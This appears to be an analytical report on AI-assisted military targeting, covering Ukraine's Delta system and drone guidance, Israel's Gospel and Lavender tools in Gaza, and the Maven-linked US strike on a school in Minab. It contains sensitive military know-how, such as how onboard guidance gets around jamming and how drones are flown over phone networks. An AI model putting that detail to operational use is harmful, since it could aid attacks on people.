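According to the most quoted figure, Delta cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from about 20 minutes to between three and five. The New York Times reported this in August 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*. Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking Russian* gives another figure, a fall from as much as 72 hours to about two minutes, but this covers only the time needed to pass on the sighting, not the strike. Admirers of GIS Arta were already claiming in 2022 that it had cut targeting time from 20 minutes to one.

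It is odd that Delta starts from 20 minutes again if GIS Arta had solved the problem in 2022. The figures probably cover different weapons, or start and stop the clock at different moments. None of them comes with a sample of strikes, a spread of times or a description of who measured them. A speed-up is plausible, because a mark on a shared map clearly travels faster than a message read out from one headquarters to the next, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

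A drone flying at 100 km/h takes three minutes to cover five kilometres. If a strike at that distance takes five minutes in total and the drone starts on the ground, about two minutes remain for everything else, including the decision. Crews that keep attack drones in the air can use the time they save to think.

The ministry's count of hits is better supported, since units must record their strikes to get credit for them. Confirmed drone hits rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. If the increase was steady, the six-month total was roughly 918,000, which is more than the 820,000 reports on results that the ministry says Delta collected over the past year. The ministry doesn't explain the difference, but one report may cover several hits, or the two counts may follow different rules.

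Units earn points for confirmed hits under a bonus programme, which encourages them to film what they do and leaves an unusually large archive. The programme also gives them a reason to overcount, and the officials who publish the totals have an interest in impressive numbers. The listed categories are personnel, vehicles, weapons, shelters and drones, with none for strikes on the wrong people. The archive could be very useful to an investigator, but only if the ministry gives access to it.

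Official claims about the AI are even vaguer. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reports that detection takes 2.2 seconds on average, with "70% accuracy for unique units". As with Maven's early accuracy figures, it isn't clear what the 70% figure measures. If it means that 70% of detections are right, 12,000 detections in a week would include about 3,600 wrong ones.

### Flying small drones from the rear

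The pilot of a small attack drone usually sits in a cellar or dugout some kilometres behind the front, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The link is usually radio, which needs a fairly clear line between the two antennas. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block that line as the drone descends. Crews extend the range by putting a relay on a mast or on a second drone. They also move the antenna away from their shelter, since the Russians can locate a transmitter and attack anyone near it.

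Many drones now trail a hair-thin optical fibre instead, which unwinds from a spool for ten or twenty kilometres, or further with the largest spools. Nobody can jam the fibre, but it adds weight and snags on trees.

A pilot can fly a drone from another city if the drone can connect to the internet through a satellite terminal or a mobile phone network. Ukraine's security service demonstrated this in June 2025, when it launched over a hundred small drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia, with the pilots connected through Russian phone networks. Most front-line pilots still work much closer to their drones. Neither army publishes figures for how many of its pilots work at different distances from the front.

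A long-distance link can cause the kind of delay that led the US Air Force to leave Predator landings to crews near the runway. At 100 km/h a drone covers 28 metres in a second, so if the picture is a second old, a pilot aiming at a moving truck will probably miss it. Low-orbit satellites have much shorter delays, but a company or a government can switch them off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges Ukraine backers to prioritize front-line gear* (2026), Zelensky was complaining by November 2026 that limits on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for governments, were causing deaths. Reporters asked a Pentagon official how the limits hindered the interception of Russian drones, but the official declined to comment.

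### Why jamming favours onboard guidance

A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with noise. It is usually near the thing it protects, so the jamming gets stronger relative to the pilot's signal as the drone approaches. If the pilot's antenna is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 m away, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times stronger (20²) in open air, because radio power falls with the square of the distance. The link therefore tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, where the pilot most needs it.

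One answer to jamming is to let the drone fly the last stretch without the pilot. The pilot finds the target on the screen and marks it while the link still works. Software on board then compares each new camera frame with the previous one to find the marked patch, and steers to keep it in the centre. At 100 km/h, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. This needs only a camera and a cheap processor, and it doesn't rely on any outside signal that could be jammed.

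A person has still chosen the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition. But nobody can call the drone back if a civilian car pulls up beside the truck, or if smoke makes the software lose the truck and lock on to something else. The next step is a drone that flies to an area and picks out a vehicle by itself, which solves the same jamming problem over a longer part of the flight. The hardware is nearly the same, but the software is allowed to do more after the link fails, and an outsider can't tell that by looking at the drone.

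Inspecting the wreck might not help either. Weapons that work without a data link are harder to verify and attribute afterwards, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A piloted drone sends back video until the link breaks. If onboard guidance then steers the drone, that part of the flight is missing from the video, unless another drone filmed it.

### What Ukrainian researchers say about control

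Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified at a congressional human rights hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI in Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers, as Military Times reported. She said the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She particularly doubted that someone supervising several such systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

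Military Times quotes no measurements to support her description of "hours to minutes". Some of the hours saved had been spent waiting for a message to get through, and removing that wait does not harm anyone's judgment. Her point is stronger where the remaining minutes also have to cover the flight. The tests she wants would help show whether judgment suffers. They would put operators under realistic time pressure and check whether they can interrupt the system and whether anyone can trace a decision afterwards.

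Full integration of AI across the battlefield may still be several years away, AP (2026) reported, although Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, thinks the technology is essential to the country's survival. A Ukrainian officer who hesitates for a few minutes may lose the chance to hit an enemy gun that is shelling his own infantry, while an officer in Wiesbaden or South Carolina risks less himself by asking for another look.

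### The Russian side

Russia has similar ambitions but discloses less about them. Its military theorists have written since Soviet times about a "reconnaissance-fire complex" that joins sensors and guns in one system. Its troops use tablets to send target locations to artillery, and drone crews often talk to the gunners directly. Claims about how fast this works come mainly from the Russian military and its opponents, and there is no Russian account comparable to the one Entous assembled from American and Ukrainian officers.

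Early in the invasion, Russia kept its commanders close to the fighting, and by May 2022 Ukraine had killed about a dozen of its generals, according to a New York Times report covered in AFP's *Pentagon denies helping Ukraine 'target' Russian generals* (2022). American officials told the Times that their intelligence had helped with many of these killings. The Pentagon denied giving Ukraine the locations of senior leaders, though the Times also reported that it had passed on details of Russia's mobile headquarters, where senior leaders tend to be.

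Russia has since built up specialised drone units that hunt Ukrainian drone pilots and their antennas as well as vehicles. Rubikon is the best known. These units give the pilots a strong reason to move further back, but the pilots then need longer links, which the Russians can try to jam.

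## Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence used software in Gaza to suggest which buildings to bomb and, according to officers who worked with it, which men to kill. Most of the software used in Ukraine instead helps soldiers find and share the positions of vehicles and guns. In Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) were fighting Hamas, an armed group whose members live in ordinary homes among about two million civilians.

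The Washington Post reported in December 2024, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that the army had set up a "targets centre" at Nevatim air base in southern Israel. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit behind much of the software, has its headquarters just north of Tel Aviv. Both sites are within about 100 km of Gaza, but the analysts knew the people they assessed mainly through intercepted calls, phone locations and pictures.

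### What each system does

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures as targets. It draws on intercepted communications, satellite images and the results of many smaller programs. One of these searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer told the Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer then enters it in the "target bank", the army's list of targets ready to attack.

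*‘A mass assassination factory’*, published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call in November 2023, draws on accounts of the bombing from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel recommended the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, another armed group, as targets. The army was also bombing what it called power targets, such as residential towers, universities and government offices. Several sources said the aim was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets were power targets. Nobody has shown publicly how many of those the Gospel proposed.

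Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Its exact method is secret, but in February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave a talk about a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) identifies this as either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool used positive unlabelled learning, in which developers give an algorithm data on people the army already suspects and on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The algorithm finds features the suspects have in common, then searches for other people who share them.

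Lavender's weakness is that its developers have no confirmed civilians to train it on. A militant's cousin can resemble a militant in the data because the two share chat groups. According to The Washington Post, a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, if Hamas files named him, or if he often changed his address and phone number. By the end of November 2023, about 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes, so changing address had become normal. It isn't publicly known whether Unit 8200 adjusted the scores for this.

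A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of listed people and alerts an operator when a listed person enters a particular place, often his family's home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool with this function but did not confirm further technical details. It also warned that phone data can't prove that a given person is in a building, since people swap phones in an emergency and locations estimated from phone masts are imprecise.

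### From a score to a strike

Lavender gives people in Gaza a score, and officers set the threshold above which a person goes on the list. A man with a hypothetical score of 80% would be listed if the threshold were 75% but not if it were 85%. An intelligence officer quoted in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) said that the length of the list "depends on where you set the bar". He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence workers.

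An analyst then reviews the man's case. Before the war, each entry in the target bank needed at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender. Two people told the Post that the army cut this to one when the war began.

Next, the staff have to find the target. Officers said they preferred to attack junior militants at home because that was easier than finding them during military activity. They usually used unguided bombs, which destroyed the whole house, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply.

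Before approving the strike, an officer compares the expected number of civilian deaths with the number allowed. The New York Times investigated these limits in December 2024 and found that the army often estimated the number of civilians from phone activity across a wide area, without tracking who was in the particular building (summarised in Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*).

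This can easily go wrong. Suppose 40 people normally live in the man's building, and three quarters of the phones in the district have moved south or gone silent. A simple model would put ten people in the building. But Israel had cut the electricity, so some phones were silent because their batteries were flat, and families who stayed may have taken in relatives. An officer with a limit of 15 would then approve the strike even if 30 people were inside.

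| Period and target | Civilian deaths officers could reportedly accept in one strike | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, senior militant | One, according to a former IDF legal adviser | NZ Herald |
| Earlier operations in general | Usually none, sometimes five, rarely ten or more | Ynet |
| From 7 October 2023, low-ranking militant | 15 or 20 | The Guardian |
| From 7 October 2023, under a written order | Up to 20 | Ynet |
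| October 2023 onwards, top commanders | More than 100 in some cases | The Guardian, Ynet |
| From November 2023, low-priority target | About half the earlier limit | Ynet |

A second order, issued on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Israeli officers said the figure was meant as a cap, but the law professor Michael Schmitt warned that mid-level officers could have read it as a quota. The army dropped the limit two days later.

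People set the threshold, the number of sources required, the weapon and the number of deaths permitted. Lavender would have given the man the same 80% score if those rules had been much stricter.

### 37,000 names and 20 seconds

The best-known figures come from six intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an investigation that +972 and Local Call published in April 2024. Four of them said Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. The officers also said the IDF approved Lavender for general use after Unit 8200 checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found it 90% accurate.

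If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 men who did not belong on it. This assumes that "90% accurate" means nine in ten of the men listed were militants, and that the sample was typical of the full list. Lowering the threshold normally adds weaker cases, so if Unit 8200 took its sample when the list was shorter, the error rate at 37,000 names was probably higher. The number of wrongful deaths could be below or above 3,700, because the army may never have attacked many of these men, while one mistaken strike on a home could kill a whole family.

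The figures also fit badly with estimates of Hamas's size. At 90% accuracy, 33,300 of the men would have been militants. Prewar American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. Even at the top of that range, Lavender would have had to find every member, plus at least 3,300 from Islamic Jihad. It's more likely that the estimates were too low, that the army was counting people outside the military wing, or that more than 10% of the names were wrong.

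The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer, who said he spent about that long on each target, checked dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the original article, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was male.

Reviewing all 37,000 men on the list at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours (37,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600), or 26 eight-hour shifts. No source claims that every man on the list got such a review.

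The analysts seem to have had time for a somewhat longer look at every name, even though they also had to vet the Gospel's suggestions and do other work. Fifty reviews of 20 seconds take less than 17 minutes, so the checks can't have filled the officer's day. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre early in the war, according to the Post's investigation in the NZ Herald. Spending three minutes on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 1,850 hours, or about six hours per soldier.

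The officers blamed pressure from their superiors. One said commanders shouted at them to bring more targets. Another defended the quick checks, arguing that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower and that the army had to accept the machine's margin of error.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF denies using AI that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own restrictions.

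The IDF also said that commanders weigh the expected military advantage against civilian harm for each strike, without using fixed ratios for categories of target. It said they base this judgment on what they know before the strike, and call off attacks that would cause excessive harm. It defended unguided bombs as standard weapons that trained pilots can drop precisely with the help of aircraft computers, and said that most of the bombs it used were guided. It accused Hamas of using civilians as shields, said it investigates exceptional incidents, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

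The IDF (2024) published a longer explanation of both tools in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. According to the IDF, the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. The analyst must examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that a name in Lavender cannot by itself establish that a man is a lawful target. It says the tools create no new intelligence and make mistakes less likely by helping analysts find relevant information.

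Much of the IDF's account is compatible with the officers' accounts, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. An army can require independent verification while its analysts check only whether a target is male. The dispute over the word "database" is also less important than it seems, because a database can hold a score for each person and an officer can treat everyone above a certain score as a target.

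The claim that the IDF uses no software to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept because it conflicts with the Unit 8200 talk about finding new terrorists, unless the army never used that tool in this war. The army also described the Gospel more boldly before the criticism began. In November 2023 it advertised "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that the system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

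### How well other evidence supports the officers

All six officers in the April investigation are unnamed, understandably, because Israelis can face prosecution for describing military technology without permission. However, this prevents outsiders from checking what each officer was in a position to see. The Guardian received their accounts from Abraham, so its article does not independently confirm them. According to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham has said that his sources include whistleblowers as well as people who think everything the army did was justified, and who therefore had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

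The claim that the allowances changed is the best supported. The Times reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and other sources, including more than 25 who were involved in approving strikes. The IDF confirmed to the newspaper that its rules for approving strikes had changed after 7 October, but insisted that it had followed the law.

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents. Three of its sources confirmed that Lavender scores people. It reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation, which suggests that 20 seconds was not the norm. But one soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another source, who may be the person who told Abraham the same thing, said that at times the only check was whether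 the target was male.

Neither the 37,000 names nor the 90% accuracy figure has such support. Unit 8200 has never published its sample, so outsiders don't know how large it was or how the unit decided that a prediction was right. The Post found that internal audits had turned up mistakes in other tools, including Arabic-language software that misinterpreted slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish this from references to the fruit.

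Later reporting has revealed more about the Israeli army's data than about its strikes. In September 2025, +972 Magazine reported that Microsoft had cut off services to Unit 8200 after learning that the army kept millions of Palestinians' intercepted calls on Microsoft's servers. Earlier that month, the magazine reported that a classified army database listed only one in four of some 6,000 detainees from Gaza as militants. This shows how often the army suspected civilians, but it doesn't measure Lavender's error rate, because soldiers can detain a man on much weaker grounds than they need to bomb his house.

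Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used any of the tools. Airwars recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, and the Times used this figure, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. No one has published a target file containing a Lavender score for any of these strikes.

### Did the software or the policy cause the harm?

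In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how American cadets use machine advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders accepted. They cite the Post's investigation, which supports their point about commanders well but can't rule out the 20-second reviews, since it also describes strikes carried out without corroboration.

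The Israeli army issued the order allowing up to 20 civilian deaths at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. It used up its existing target bank within days, and only then came to rely heavily on the Gospel for new targets. The looser rules therefore applied from the start to targets that analysts had compiled over years.

The Times describes two attacks on the same man, Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Islamic Jihad. In 2014 the army phoned his neighbours and fired a small warning shot at the roof before it bombed his house, and everyone got out, including him. On 10 October 2023 it bombed a house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family. The army could identify him without an algorithm, but by 2023 it was willing to kill more of his relatives.

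An army with a permissive rule kills fewer people if it runs out of targets. Officers told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* says the army created its targeting directorate to prevent such shortages. In the first 35 days of this war, the army attacked 15,000 targets, about 430 a day. One officer said that if a strike did not go ahead, officers went on to the next name, because "you have another 36,000 waiting".

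It's unclear how many of those 15,000 targets came from the Gospel. At Kochavi's rate of 100 a day, the system would have produced 3,500 in that time, but the IDF announced on 2 November that the Gospel had helped it hit 12,000. Either the Gospel had become several times faster since 2021, or the IDF was counting targets that people had found and the software had only helped to process.

The software and the looser rules made each other more dangerous. Lavender gave officers far more names than they would otherwise have had, and the rules let them bomb junior militants at home with their families, which the 2014 limits would have prevented in most cases. On the available evidence, the policy explains most of the rise in the number of civilians the army would risk in a single strike, and the software helps explain how the army could keep up the pace of its strikes. Experts in law and AI told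 +972 Magazine much the same, blaming the killing on human decisions rather than on a machine out of control.

The software may have influenced the people who made those decisions. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, told Arab News in September 2026 that AI doesn't remove human responsibility for mistakes but makes people feel it less, so they may become more willing to use force. One of the Lavender officers said something similar. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, he said, and "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He meant this partly as praise, because he trusted a statistical tool more than a grieving soldier. Such a tool could restrain a vengeful analyst who had to justify overruling it to add a name, but not when a commander has lowered the threshold and wants more targets.

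Commanders may not have known how much they were relying on AI. Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. One doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew.

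## The 2026 war on Iran and the school strike in Minab

The United States began bombing Iran at more than twice the daily rate of Israel's first weeks in Gaza. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that after 38 days the White House put the total at over 13,000 targets. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's count.

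One of the targets on the first day of the war was an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials who worked on it told Bloomberg that old intelligence, a rushed schedule and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System all contributed. The public probably knows more about the role of such software in this strike than in any earlier fatal American mistake, but nearly all of the information comes from anonymous sources.

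### What officials said about AI

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, confirmed in a video briefing on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". He said they helped staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. He also said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a bolder claim the same day, that AI tools can turn work that took hours or even days into seconds.

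Cooper's statement about human authority may well be true, but like the phrase "in the loop", it doesn't show how much time or evidence the officers had.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, added the next day that Maven's proposed courses of action included the direction of attack and the munitions to use. The Washington Post reported that Maven also generated and prioritised targets in the Iran campaign.

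It's still unclear what "generated" means here. Software can find a missile launcher that nobody knew about, or it can sort a list of places that people entered years ago, and officials use much the same words for both. No published figure shows how many of the 13,000 targets came from each process.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is disputed too. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces hit almost exactly that many targets that day, so someone probably merged two separate figures. The claim also conflicts with Defense One's account, in which Claude recommended no targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), from the news site Semafor, says that Claude's job is to scan and summarise documents.

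### How much checking was possible

The first day's pace was one target every 86 seconds. It is more useful to ask how many people a proper recheck would have needed at that pace than how long anyone spent on a decision, which the figure doesn't measure.

If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each target, opening the file, comparing a recent satellite image with the old one and searching for the place online, a thousand targets take 500 hours. Finishing within a day would require 21 desks staffed around the clock (500 ÷ 24), or about 63 people in eight-hour shifts. Reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Semafor's sources. With 48 hours, 11 desks would be enough.

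The half hour is only an illustration, and some targets would take much longer. If one in twenty needed another four hours, the total would rise to 700 hours. Trained people are also scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, says that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

The pace of the strikes would have made rechecking targets harder, but a command that could plan 1,000 strikes could presumably have found a few dozen people to do it, particularly for fixed sites it had known about for years.

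People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check how it fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this in several minutes. They could have spent the time saved verifying what was inside the buildings, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that they did.

### How a school stayed on the target list

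The school was called Shajareh Tayyebeh, Persian for "Good Tree". It was one of more than 30 schools with that name, set up for families with close ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, or to other state institutions. Some pupils in Minab were children of officers at the neighbouring Guard base, and others came from local families, most of whom belong to the Baluch minority. The building had once been part of the base. According to AP, the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade before the strike.

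By 2017 commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances that separated the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, which Reuters found after the strike.

American records still described the site as a Guard facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the main database of foreign military sites, had labelled the school as a target and passed this on to Central Command, according to a New York Times report relayed by Gizmodo. Investigators did not yet fully understand how the wrong information had got through. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

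At least one analyst noticed the problem and in 2019 recorded changes at the site in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the main target database. Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. Bloomberg reported that the analyst described modifications to the site, while an American official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A note about a new wall might not have stopped the strike even if the target developers had seen it, but a note identifying a school should have. The official said the target developers didn't know about the school.

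Other people reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* recounts a June New York Times report that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because an image from about 2019 should have shown the pitch and painted walls visible in 2018. The military's image may have been less clear, or its reported age may be slightly wrong. It's also possible that the image showed these features and nobody recognised them as signs of a school, in which case a newer image might not have helped much.

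The Pentagon's no-strike list is supposed to protect schools, but Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that everyone there knew the list was out of date.

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites sources who told CNN that important databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

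Commanders could also have asked intelligence agencies to vet the target, an optional step in American targeting. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it here. Central Command's team for preventing harm to civilians, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, did not review the site. At half an hour per target, that person would have needed more than two months of eight-hour days to review the first 1,000 targets.

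### From the Maven list to the strike

In late February, planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's navy, which operates in the Strait of Hormuz, was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, into Maven along with other possible targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

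Maven may have ranked the site correctly given its data, since a naval base 26 km from the strait is a sensible early target in such a war. But some staff expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence behind a target was old or inconsistent. The officials who described this to Bloomberg did not know where the expectation came from. Palantir said it was "not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

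Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran. News that bombs were falling on Tehran reached the school soon after 9:40, and the staff began calling parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father arrived quickly and took his ten-year-old son. Two younger relatives told him that their father was on the way, so he left without them and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

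The strike came at about 10:45, according to the provincial governor. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school, but its analysis of satellite images found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. A preschool teacher described one blast that shattered the windows and another soon after, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

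Distance explains little about the strike on the school, although the people who planned and carried it out didn't need to see the schoolyard. Central Command's headquarters is in Florida, and ships or submarines can launch a Tomahawk from hundreds of kilometres away. But a planner in Qatar would have found the same entry in the same database, and an analyst anywhere could have looked at the best evidence about the building, which came from satellites.

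### How many people died

Investigators had no access to Minab, Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and the authorities published no list of names. AP says families feared reprisals for speaking to foreigners. The most detailed Iranian count of the dead, which DeCamp cites in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), came from the prosecutor in Minab. He listed 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and one teacher's unborn child. Early press reports, including Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), gave higher totals.

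| Who counted | Deaths | Children | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, first evening | At least 108 bodies | Not stated | AP |
| Press reports, March | At least 165 or at least 175 | Many or most of the dead | Michigan Public, The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Iranian state media | 168, or 182 | 168 in the higher figure | AP, Cohen |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
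| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 identified | AP |

Airwars has the strongest count because it identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The difference between 120 and 123 children could be because some of the children were not pupils at the school.

The higher figure for state media comes from CNN's report of 168 children and 14 adults. AP gives 168 as the total, which fits the other counts better. Officials had a reason to keep the number because it became a political symbol in Iran, where the football team wore it on golden pins at the World Cup, but the official figures are close to the independent ones.

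### Old data, haste or software?

Semafor's sources blamed human analysts, who they said failed to recognise changes in satellite pictures and either missed public information about the school or didn't add it to the database. The site would then have stayed on a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades. Officials gave the New York Times a similar account, saying that new technology was an unlikely cause and citing "human error in wartime".

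Earlier strikes support this view. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof compares the Minab strike with the 2021 Kabul strike and a 2015 American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The 2015 attack happened before Project Maven existed, which shows that armed forces can attack the wrong building without AI.

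But the Semafor article appeared on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike. Its sources were former officers and people who knew about parts of the campaign, and much of what they described was how the United States normally selects targets. Bloomberg's later accounts came from officials directly involved in the investigation. They agreed that the old entry was wrong, but also described the compressed schedule and the reliance on Maven.

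Semafor also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it can take in more information than people, and even an internet search would have found the school. This is plausible if someone has set up the software to run such a search, but the software Central Command used had the site in its list and recommended attacking it.

The three explanations can all be true. Nobody would have attacked the school without the wrong entry, however fast the staff worked, but a careful recheck might still have saved it. The dispute is therefore mainly about why nobody caught an old mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify targeting failures even when it did not create the faulty intelligence.

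Records of the last review before the strike could help settle this. If a reviewer studied the Minab file for 25 minutes and still saw a naval base, the fault was mostly in the data or in how the reviewer read the images. If the reviewer had the file open for only 40 seconds because 80 more files were waiting, haste was the more important cause. If the reviewer had time to check but decided not to, because Maven had shown no warning, that would be automation bias.

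Investigators would also need to know whether Maven displayed, next to the Minab entry, the database warnings that CNN's sources described. If it did and a commander clicked past them, blaming the software would make little sense. If Maven imported the entry without the warning, it kept users from seeing something that users of the older system could have seen. Palantir's denial doesn't settle this, because a program can work as designed and still leave out the age of its data.

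Investigators could learn more by comparing Minab with other targets than by examining its file alone. They could sample fixed sites from the first day and check how many entries were wrong. If errors were just as common among targets that staff had reviewed without time pressure, more time would not have helped much. If errors were concentrated among late additions, the schedule would be the more likely cause. Targets that staff had processed without Maven would be the best comparison for judging the software, if there were enough of them.

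Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. Running it on the target list as it stood in February would show whether it flags the school. If it does, the information needed to question the target was already available to the software. If it doesn't, the Pentagon should be careful about treating the function as a solution to this kind of error.

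The outdated entry is the best supported cause on present evidence, since every account includes it. The case for haste is also fairly strong, because both the officials from the investigation and CNN's separate sources describe it. The evidence about software is that people trusted Maven to do a check that its maker says it was never responsible for. That was a failure in how Central Command used Maven, but it doesn't show that the strike would have been avoided without the software.

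Legally, this ranking matters less than what the attackers could have done to verify the target. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. It found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another American attack that day amounted to war crimes. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. The estimate of 21 reviewers is rough, but it supports the view that a basic check was feasible.

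### The unreleased investigation

Within a week of the strike, the American military had completed the first two of its three usual stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial review had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon opened a formal investigation soon afterwards and put a general from outside Central Command in charge of it.

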